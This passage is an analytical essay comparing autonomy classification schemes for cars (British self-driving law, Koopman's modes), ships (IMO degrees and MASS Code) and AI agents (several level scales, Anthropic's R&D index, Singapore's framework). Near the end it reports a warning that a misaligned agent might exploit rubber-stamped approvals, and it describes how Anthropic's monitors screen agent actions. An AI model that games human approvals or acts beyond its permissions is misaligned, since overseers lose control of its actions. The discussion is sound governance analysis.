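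## Rules written without a numbered scale

American regulators borrowed the J3016 levels because the definitions already existed. British lawmakers could have done the same, and the world's shipping regulator had devised its own four-point scale, but both wrote their rules without numbered levels. Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised California's handling of Tesla, has also proposed replacing the levels with named driving modes when talking to the public. All three still use categories, and the new categories also have awkward boundaries.

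### Britain's legal test

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission advise on law reform. At the government's request, they consulted three times on automated vehicles, received 404 written responses and published a joint report in January 2022. In it, they explain all six SAE levels because readers need them to compare countries, but they don't tie their legal tests to any level.

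The Commissions' main reason for not using levels was that a level records only the manufacturer's intention, which tests can't confirm. They wanted to free the person in the driving seat from blame for how the car drives, but somebody has to check that the car can drive without that person before the law does this.

The levels had also confused people working in the field, who differed considerably during the consultations over what each level covered. A common mistake was to think that only a Level 5 car can finish a trip without human help. A Level 4 car can also do so if the whole trip is within its design domain. The Commissions found Level 3 the most difficult, because safety can still depend on someone who has stopped watching the road.

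They proposed replacing the levels with one test, in which an official decides whether each feature can drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. A feature that passes is "self-driving". Any other feature only supports a driver, who remains responsible.

A self-driving feature may still ask the person to take over. The request must be clear, engage more than one sense (for example, with a sound and a vibrating seat) and give the person enough time to understand the situation. If the person doesn't respond, the car must reduce the risk of a crash itself, usually by stopping.

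Cars at the same level can get different results under the British test. Suppose two carmakers sell Level 3 features for motorway traffic jams. If the person ignores a request to take over, one car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, while the other carries on until it meets something it can't handle. The first might pass the test, but the second would fail.

The Commissions chose the term "self-driving" partly because SAE International discourages it. Since the term had no fixed technical meaning, lawmakers could give it a legal meaning. The Commissions also recommended making it an offence to describe a feature as self-driving unless an official had authorised it. They advised against using "autonomous" in legislation, partly because a car with an empty driving seat may still rely on people in a remote centre.

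Parliament adopted most of this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but it used the word "autonomously". A vehicle satisfies the Act's self-driving test if both its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

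The other half depends on the word "safely". In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, which informed Parliament of the plans, Lightwood (2026) says the government proposes that self-driving cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft principles cover matters such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the state of the road.

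In Britain, officials apply the general standard of "careful and competent" driving when they authorise a vehicle, before anyone uses the feature on the road. That judgement is demanding, but the resulting category is simple to apply. After a crash, the police mainly have to find out whether an authorised feature was switched on, because that determines who owed which duties.

Authorisation is separate from the technical approval a car needs before it can be sold. In December 2021, the German authorities approved a Mercedes feature under a United Nations regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane in slow motorway traffic. Under the Commissions' scheme, that approval would meet the technical requirement in Britain, but nobody could lawfully use the feature in self-driving mode until the British authority had also authorised it.

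### With and without a user-in-charge

When officials authorise a self-driving feature, they also decide whether it needs a *user-in-charge*. This is a person in the vehicle who can reach the controls and is qualified and fit to drive, but doesn't have to watch the road while the feature is on. A driverless taxi doesn't need one, but a car that drives itself only on motorways does, because somebody has to drive after the exit.

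In the Commissions' scheme, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for each authorised vehicle and must have enough money to organise a recall. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge has not committed an offence. The company instead faces warnings, civil penalties or, in extreme cases, the loss of its authorisation.

The user-in-charge keeps the duties that have nothing to do with steering, braking or watching the road. Suppose a father is reading a newspaper while the car drives his family along a motorway. The company is responsible if the car follows a lorry too closely, but the father is responsible if his nine-year-old daughter takes off her seat belt. He also has to insure the car, secure the luggage, report an accident and check that the car has parked legally before he walks away.

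If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee it. The operator is an organisation whose staff normally work in a remote centre and respond when a car meets a problem it can't solve or is in a collision. To get a licence, the operator must show how it will keep the cars connected, train its staff and deal with boredom and inattention. The manufacturer and the operator can be the same company.

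J3016 classes both a driverless taxi and a motorway feature that can always bring itself to a safe stop as Level 4, although the people involved have quite different duties. The British categories follow those duties more closely than the levels do.

Parliament dropped the numbers and kept discrete categories. The categories are still slightly ordered, because some cars need a person as user-in-charge and others don't. But no category is a step towards the next, and a company can apply for either kind of authorisation.

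The hardest boundary to draw is probably between overseeing a car and monitoring it. The Commissions say that if a system needs an individual to monitor the driving, the car is not self-driving and somebody is driving it remotely. Suppose an operator's employee watches video from 20 taxis and can stop any of them. She is overseeing the taxis if they would be safe without her, but if the company relies on her to spot pedestrians that the software misses, she is monitoring them and they are not self-driving. Both cases would look the same from the control room, so officials would have to study the company's evidence about how safe the cars are by themselves.

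People can also disagree about how ready a user-in-charge has to be. The law allows users to stop watching the road but requires them to notice an alarm and take over, so officials have to decide how much time someone absorbed in a film needs to do that.

Named categories can also be too fine. The Commissions first proposed treating passenger services separately from other vehicles with no responsible person on board. Many respondents said the distinctions were too complex and hard to apply, and the Commissions replaced them with a single licensing scheme.

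### The four degrees of ship autonomy

Shipping has the clearest case of a regulator that used a scale and then stopped. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began checking whether its treaties would work for ships with fewer people on board or none. For this review it defined four degrees of autonomy, which appear on the page IMO's *Autonomous shipping*:

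- **Degree one.** Seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automated processes.
- **Degree two.** People elsewhere control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
- **Degree three.** People elsewhere control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- **Degree four.** The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The degrees suited the review fairly well. A rule that assumes someone is on the bridge makes sense at degree one but has to change at degree three. The IMO said from the start that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship might operate at more than one of them during a single voyage.

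The degrees work less well for classifying ships, because they combine where the people are with whether a person or software makes the decisions. A ship whose software navigates while a crew looks after the engines has no obvious place on the list, because it has seafarers on board, as at degree one, and software that decides, as at degree four.

IACS (2022), the association of the societies that inspect and certify ships, noted that several governments taking part in the review had developed their own assumptions and interpretations of the degrees of autonomy. It also pointed to a proposal to focus on autonomous functions and tasks instead.

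People then began using the degrees in paperwork the IMO had not designed them for. Writing for the marine insurer West P&I, Crossley (2026) reported in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* that shipowners had to declare a "degree of autonomy" for ordinary ships. Read literally, degree one covers a large part of the world's fleet, since crews everywhere use automated engine rooms and navigation aids. Crossley advised owners of ordinary ships to answer "Not applicable".

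### Whether the new code keeps the degrees

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, and accounts of it conflict. Morgan (2026), writing for the shipping news site gCaptain in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, says the code "covers four degrees of autonomy" and lists them. Kasimatis, writing for the classification society DNV in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, says the code applies to individual functions as well as whole ships.

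The code's wording supports Kasimatis. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has no numbered degrees in its definitions, its rules on modes of operation or the certificates that ships must carry. Under the code, governments are to apply the provisions to individual functions even when people on board handle the others. The closest it comes to the old scale is defining an autonomous ship as one that can operate without human interaction "to a varying degree". Shahbakhsh (2026) points out in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* that the four degrees still appear in the IMO's background material, which Morgan may have relied on.

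Classifying a ship now takes two steps. The first is to decide whether the code applies, which requires more than extra automation. The ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew on board would otherwise perform. The country where the owner registers the ship (its flag state) must also consider the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for it.

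The second step is to fill in a record that stays with the ship's safety certificate. For each part of a voyage, it lists each function, the modes in which the ship can perform it, who or what performs it and from where, and who or what supervises it and from where. With invented entries, part of a record might look like this:

| Part of voyage | Function | Mode | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
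| Open sea | Navigation | Autonomous | Software on board | Officer on the bridge |
| Open sea | Running the engines | Remotely operated | Engineer ashore | Officer on the bridge |
| Port approach | Navigation | Remotely operated | Navigator ashore | Officer on the bridge |

This ship has no overall degree of autonomy and does not need one. The record is an autonomy profile, so the IMO has come closer than any other regulator discussed here to meeting the radical demand to abandon levels.

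The code's definition of a "control action" covers the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000, from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

The record also states the limits within which the ship can operate safely, and the code distinguishes the limits of one system from those of the whole ship. If fog blinds the cameras, the camera system has left its design domain, but the ship is only in a "degraded state" if its radar is good enough for it to continue safely. If the ship as a whole can no longer stay within its limits, it has to enter a fallback state that its designers planned, such as holding its position. If that fails, a contingency plan takes over. J3016's single column for fallback doesn't include this level of detail.

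The drawback of this approach is the length of the paperwork. The form allows three modes for each function in each part of the voyage, so a ship with six functions and four parts to its voyage could need 72 rows. The company also has to submit risk assessments, a testing plan and a summary of which tasks fall to people in normal conditions and emergencies. The flag state may have to carry out another review when something changes. In the code's example, a remote centre approved to control one ship might need a review if it adds a second. This amount of work is reasonable for a cargo ship, but a police officer checking a car at the roadside could not use such a record.

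### Disputes the code leaves open

The code still has categories, and the most important one determines whether a ship needs the special certificate. An ordinary autopilot arguably augments a helmsman's work, so the problem Crossley described with degree one could recur. The code leaves the decision to the flag state, so two countries could reasonably disagree about the same ship. A certificate also lapses when a ship changes flag, and the new flag state has to be satisfied before it issues another.

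The word "autonomous" also causes problems. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analysed an advanced draft of the code and saw a contradiction between functions that work without human intervention and a requirement for human oversight. The contradiction is milder than it looks, because software can choose a ship's course by itself while an officer watches and can overrule it.

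Under the adopted code, the responsible people should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, which goes further than a power to overrule them. Such readiness is hard to guarantee on a ship with no crew whose satellite link can fail, and the research on operators gives little reason to think that people who rarely intervene will always do it well. Every ship must also have a human master with the means to intervene, although the master may be ashore.

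Friedman also asks whether software in a remote centre can run a ship. The adopted definitions don't fully settle this. A remote *operator* has to be a person, but remote *operation* means only that something outside the ship operates its functions, and either a human or software can perform a function. Officials could disagree over whether a ship controlled by a computer in Oslo is autonomous, remotely operated or both. They could still record that software ashore runs the ship, which is more useful to an inspector than the label.

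### Koopman's driver-centred modes

*A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) sorts driving into modes by what the person has to do. Koopman would leave the SAE levels to engineers and use his modes with consumers and legislators. The SAE standard, J3016, covers only the driving itself, and he adds a driver's other safety duties, such as buckling up children and dealing with the aftermath of a crash.

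| Mode | Who drives | Who makes sure the driving is safe | Who handles other safety tasks | Who is responsible for a driving mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Person | Person | Person | The driver |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Person | Person | The driver, unless no reasonable driver could have intervened |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Person | Not the person on board |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | No human driver to blame |
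| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Trained safety driver | The testing organisation |

One car can use several modes. It might be Autonomous in a specially equipped garage, Automated on a motorway, Supervised on certain main roads and Assistive everywhere else. Koopman requires that the car be in exactly one mode at a time and that the driver know which.

He dropped the numbers but kept the modes in order. In the first four rows of the table, each mode adds one job to those the vehicle already does in the mode before it. These modes are therefore more strictly ordered than the levels in J3016, which puts steering alone and speed control alone at the same level.

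Koopman places road testing outside the order of the other modes. It divides the work in the same way as Supervised mode, but the driver has special training and the testing organisation takes responsibility. J3016 has no such category, so a bystander would learn more from Koopman's version about what is happening on the street.

Level 3 is hard to classify here as well. Koopman puts it under Supervised, because he reads J3016 as leaving the person responsible for noticing some failures that come without warning. The Law Commissions emphasise that a Level 3 user doesn't have to monitor the road. Both positions have some basis, since the user may look away but must still respond to an obvious failure of the vehicle. The same traffic-jam feature could therefore be Supervised for Koopman and self-driving in Britain. If Koopman accepted that the feature could always stop itself safely, it would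 be closer to his Automated category.

His modes also require two difficult judgements. One is whether a driver could reasonably have intervened in Supervised mode. At 110 kilometres an hour a car covers about 31 metres a second, so if it suddenly swerves towards a barrier 15 metres away, the driver has about half a second and can do almost nothing. If it drifts towards the barrier over five seconds, an attentive driver could correct it. Courts would have to decide the cases in between, but they would at least consider what a person can do, which critics of Level 2 say the law neglects.

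Koopman's other judgement is that a car able to turn at junctions is too demanding for an ordinary driver to supervise safely, and is probably a test vehicle. On that view, a customer using Tesla's software on city streets would be road-testing it, and Tesla would be responsible for the result. A regulator would find it much easier to check whether a car turns at junctions than to check what its maker intends. But the rule is crude, because turning at an empty country crossroads may be easier to supervise than motorway driving in heavy rain, and Koopman offers no experiment to show that junctions are the right place to draw the line. He also doesn't test whether drivers understand his words better than numbers, and "Automated" and "Autonomous" seem easy to confuse.

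### Very little experience so far

Nobody yet knows how well these alternatives work. In Britain, the first major operational part of the 2024 Act, on permits for automated passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. The main authorisation scheme, which depends on the safety principles, has not started. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments on ten draft principles. The government plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027.

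A separate call for evidence on how authorisation and investigations should work closed in March 2026. The government had not published a response when the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* that summer. An earlier law, from 2018, let a minister list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) report that the list was still empty in June 2026. So no British court has had to decide whether someone was a user-in-charge or a driver.

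The shipping code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. The IMO planned to start work in December 2026 on a framework for learning from how the code is used, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It expects to adopt a compulsory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Ships with autonomous technology were sailing before the code existed. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, for example, has operated under human supervision since 2022.

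A lack of disputes in the first few months would be weak evidence that the new categories are clear, because so few people have had to apply them. The IMO could get better evidence from a small test: send the plans for the same ten ships to several flag states, and ask each to decide which ships need the special certificate and to fill in the record. If the answers differed as much as governments' readings of the four degrees did, removing the numbers would not have reduced the confusion.

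## The same dispute over AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a job and carry it out with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's payment software. Companies began marketing agents heavily in late 2024, and within months researchers proposed levels of autonomy for them.

A carmaker needs years of engineering to turn a Level 2 feature into a Level 4 one, but the owner of an AI agent can sometimes make a comparable change by switching off a request for approval. A scale for agents therefore has to grade something that can change from day to day.

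### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

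| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises articles and completes code on request. | The user controls the whole job |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks between them. | Take over the agent's work at any time |
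| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable. | Comment, pause or request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs something such as a password or confirmation of the report's format. | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything and works around any obstacles. | Read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

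Feng and colleagues want developers to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately instead of raising it whenever the agent becomes more capable. A very capable agent can work at L1 for someone trying to learn a skill. A program that can only do sums is highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised all day.

Feng and colleagues' levels are meant to grade only how far the agent acts without the user, which avoids the confusion between self-sufficiency and self-directedness that Bradshaw and colleagues complained about. The order makes sense by that measure, since each level gives the user less to do. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and they don't claim that a higher level is better.

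But their method of measuring the level brings the confusion back. In an *assisted evaluation*, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is L5. If it fails, a person starts approving or rejecting its actions, as at L4, then gives advice, as at L3, and so on until the agent passes.

Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of the tasks alone, 75 per cent with approvals and 90 per cent with advice. It is L5 if the pass mark is 55 per cent, L4 if it is 70 and L3 if it is 80. Easier tasks would also raise its level without any change to its design. The test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. Counting how often the agent stops to involve the user would fit the definition better, and Feng and colleagues describe the aim as measuring the involvement an agent requests.

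Level names can also mislead people who move between scales. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, included in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues reverse the two because they name the user's role, while Morris and colleagues name the AI's.

### Four ratings instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile of four separate ratings, each from 0 to 5:

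- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Its six grades are adapted from the SAE driving levels.
- **Efficacy** is how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into many competing parts, to generating new goals without limit.
- **Generality** runs from no useful ability, through a single speciality such as one game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

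They work out profiles for four systems. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, and the Claude model in the table dates from 2024 and could operate a computer.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A scale of autonomy alone would not distinguish AlphaGo from Claude. The two have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can send instructions to other people's software.

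The profiles also have the same ordering problem as the airliner's cockpit. Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo on every rating, and the Waymo car scores at least as high as AlphaGo on every rating, but the other three pairs have no clear order. For instance, the Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each rating for a different regulatory decision. Autonomy determines how closely someone should monitor the agent, and efficacy determines how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality helps show whether rules for one industry will be enough. A regulator could therefore set a threshold on one rating and ignore the rest, which is much easier than writing a rule for each of the 6⁴ = 1,296 possible profiles.

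Replacing one scale with four still leaves levels, though, and the efficacy scale combines separate properties in one rating, which profiles are supposed to avoid. It merges the agent's power with the kind of environment it works in. A rating of 3 could mean a robot with slight effects on the physical world, an adviser with a substantial influence on people's decisions, or a program with almost complete control of a simulation, and an inspector would need to know which. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the efficacy ratings initial guidance and accept that the weights may have to change from one use to another.

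They also point out that adding a tool, a memory or many users can change an agent's profile, even if the underlying model stays the same. They recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. The objection that a level alone ignores context therefore applies strongly to agents, and a profile answers it only if kept up to date.

### Levels as a reason to stop

The Defense Science Board worried that a scale ending in "fully autonomous" would look like a plan to reach full autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale to argue for stopping before the top level.

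The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, grade agents by how much the language model controls the program around it. At the lowest of their five levels, the model's text has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it decides which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, whether to keep going and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

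Mitchell and colleagues examined product descriptions, news reports and research to see how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that giving up more control brings more risk. For example, an agent that takes many steps can build on a mistake such as choosing the wrong tool. Some benefits also grow, such as how much the agent helps the user, but the researchers find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify the foreseeable harm.

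Their evidence consists of documented claims and examples. They did not compare how often agents at each level cause harm, so their conclusion that risk rises with every level is plausible but untested. A lower-level agent with access to a bank account might easily be more dangerous than a top-level agent in a sealed test environment.

Even so, a scale doesn't have to encourage people to aim for its higher levels. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to adopt levels widely so that everyone can see which systems are close to the limit. This weakens the claim that levels inherently promote removing people. Other developers may still treat the top level as a target, but none of these proposals gives evidence that a scale has led anyone to build a worse agent.

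### A coding agent that cannot merge

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a discount code to an online shop. The agent can freely edit files and run tests in a copy of the shop's software, but it needs the developer's approval to *merge* its changes, which means adding them to the main version.

Feng and colleagues would class this as an L4 agent because it does the work alone and involves the developer only to approve a consequential action. If it also consulted the developer about how the discount should work, it would be closer to L3.

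The profile that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose takes longer to fill in:

| Rating | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | The agent does most of the work alone but depends on a person for a critical decision |
| Efficacy | About 3 | It can change real software, though its changes reach the main version only through a person |
| Goal complexity | 3 or 4 | It breaks the job into parts and has to balance them, for example by adding the discount without breaking the checkout |
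| Generality | 2 | It handles a group of related programming tasks |

Efficacy is the hardest to rate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones in which the agent affects the outside world only through people. Live software that takes payments without human help doesn't fit neatly into any of these. They gave Claude a 3 for a similar mix of influencing the world indirectly and operating a computer directly, so a 3 is reasonable here.

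Mitchell and colleagues might put the agent at the top of their scale, because it writes and runs new code. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which could exclude an agent confined to a copy. *Defining AI Agents* holds that no fully autonomous agents are operating yet. People need to agree on a scale before they can settle whether such agents exist.

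The L4 label is useful to the developer because it describes their role, but it would be the same if the software controlled a hospital's drug pumps. The efficacy rating at least prompts someone to ask what the software does. The profile describes the developer's role less clearly than the label does, because its autonomy rating would not show whether they approve only the merge or every important design choice, or whether they can take over halfway through.

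Both schemes also leave out what the agent could do before it requests approval. Running a test means running code, so if the copy has an internet connection and a working password for the customer database, a faulty test could delete or leak customers' records hours before the merge request. A short list of permissions would be more useful here than either grade. It would cover which folders the agent can edit, whether it can reach the internet, which passwords it holds and which actions need approval.

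If the developer stops approving changes and lets the agent merge whenever the tests pass, the agent moves towards L5 without becoming more capable. This supports the claim by Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design choice. But it also means that a level describes one configuration of the agent, so a level assigned to the product at release could be wrong within a day of use.

### Grading the work instead of the agent

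In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies.

The index gives levels to pieces of work, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI had listed more than sixty tasks that go into AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, describing the list as a first attempt. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels as Anthropic uses them:

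- **AL3, "collaborates".** The AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads".** The AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous.** The AI could find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Subtracting the 26 per cent that Claude led leaves at least 64 per cent at AL3.

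Grading tasks answers much of the objection that a system has no single level. Claude collaborates on some work and leads other work, and the index can include both without assigning Claude a single level. Anthropic's figures are better evidence for this than the Defense Science Board's drone example, because they come from records of work at one company.

However, the objection can also apply within a single task. Claude might write and run an experiment almost alone while a researcher decides whether to believe the result. Calling the whole task AL4 would hide the part a person still does. Dividing it into two tasks would fix this, but then the share at each level would depend partly on how finely someone divided the work.

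The share also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 take an hour each while the other 74 take ten hours each. Claude then leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only 26 of the 766 hours, or about 3 per cent. Two companies could also report the same 26 per cent when one lets its AI write routine tests and the other lets it choose what to research. A single number is convenient for a headline, but a regulator would need the results for each kind of task.

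Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Small rating errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, but the exact final figure is less certain. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

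An increase in AI-led work does not measure how much faster research is going. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude may also speed up the work on which it only collaborates.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't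 fully check the conclusion.

Unlike SAE International, Anthropic openly uses its levels to track progress towards AI that could build its own successor. This is a fair use of an ordered scale, since the index counts work that has already moved between levels. The index can't show that the remaining work will move at the same pace, because the tasks that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

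Other researchers have produced another scale with almost the same labels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, with AL4 the highest. On the scale in Anthropic's index, AL4 still involves a supervising human and has another level above it.

### Levels in rules for agents

In January 2026 Singapore launched a framework for companies that use AI agents. The announcement from its digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. Apolitical reports that a revised version followed in May, after more than 60 organisations responded, and added accounts of more than ten real deployments.

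Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes four steps. A company assesses the risks and limits the agent's powers, makes people accountable at critical points, applies technical controls throughout the agent's life, and gives users information and training. None of these steps is to assign a numbered level, although assessing the risks could well involve judging how freely an agent acts. The online shop, for example, could restrict the coding agent to certain folders and name the person who approves merges.

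Singapore's framework offers guidance, so it has less need than a traffic law for a sharp line between sets of duties. Governments that want such lines can draw them by risk instead of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the European Union's AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, both of which match safeguards to the level of risk. They think both could do more to address what is distinctive about agents.

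*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting the agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels of autonomy from Feng and colleagues and requires stricter controls at higher levels. It also cites the driving levels as proof that a scale can support regulation. The analogy is only partly sound, because an agent's user may be able to change its level with a setting, whereas a driving feature keeps its level until the maker redesigns it.

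To deal with this, Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence of how it behaves. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. This would stop developers from classifying their own agents, the way Uber and Tesla classified their own cars. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed.

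Renewal could be a heavy burden for a company that gives its agent a new tool every week, although Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for small changes. They also point out that a rule applying only to L5 agents would miss some L4 agents with similar risks. An L4 agent that can make money after one click of approval, for example, is about as risky as an L5 agent that can make money by itself.

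### What an approval is worth

The safety of an L4 agent depends heavily on whether its user reads what they approve. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and warn that an agent with aims contrary to its user's might exploit this habit to get risky actions approved. According to Computer Weekly, Singapore's regulator also warns that people tend to trust a system too much after it has performed reliably. These are reasons for concern, but neither the five-level scheme nor the four-part profile includes an experiment on how users behave.

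The research on drivers and plant operators can't settle the dispute, because a developer doesn't have to react in seconds and can spend an hour on a merge request. The number of requests is more likely to be the problem. Reading 40 a day for ten minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, so the developer will be tempted to skim. The agent is still classed as L4 even if the developer spends only ten seconds on each request.

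Anthropic's monitoring shows that people can do little of the checking at a large scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions analysed, or over 21,000 in a month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

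These figures don't show how much work goes unread, because the researchers who assign it may check much of it themselves. But the condition for AL4, "a person supervises", could describe someone who studies every result or someone who hears only about emergencies. A company could test its approvers by planting harmless faults in some merge requests and recording how many they catch as the number of daily requests rises.
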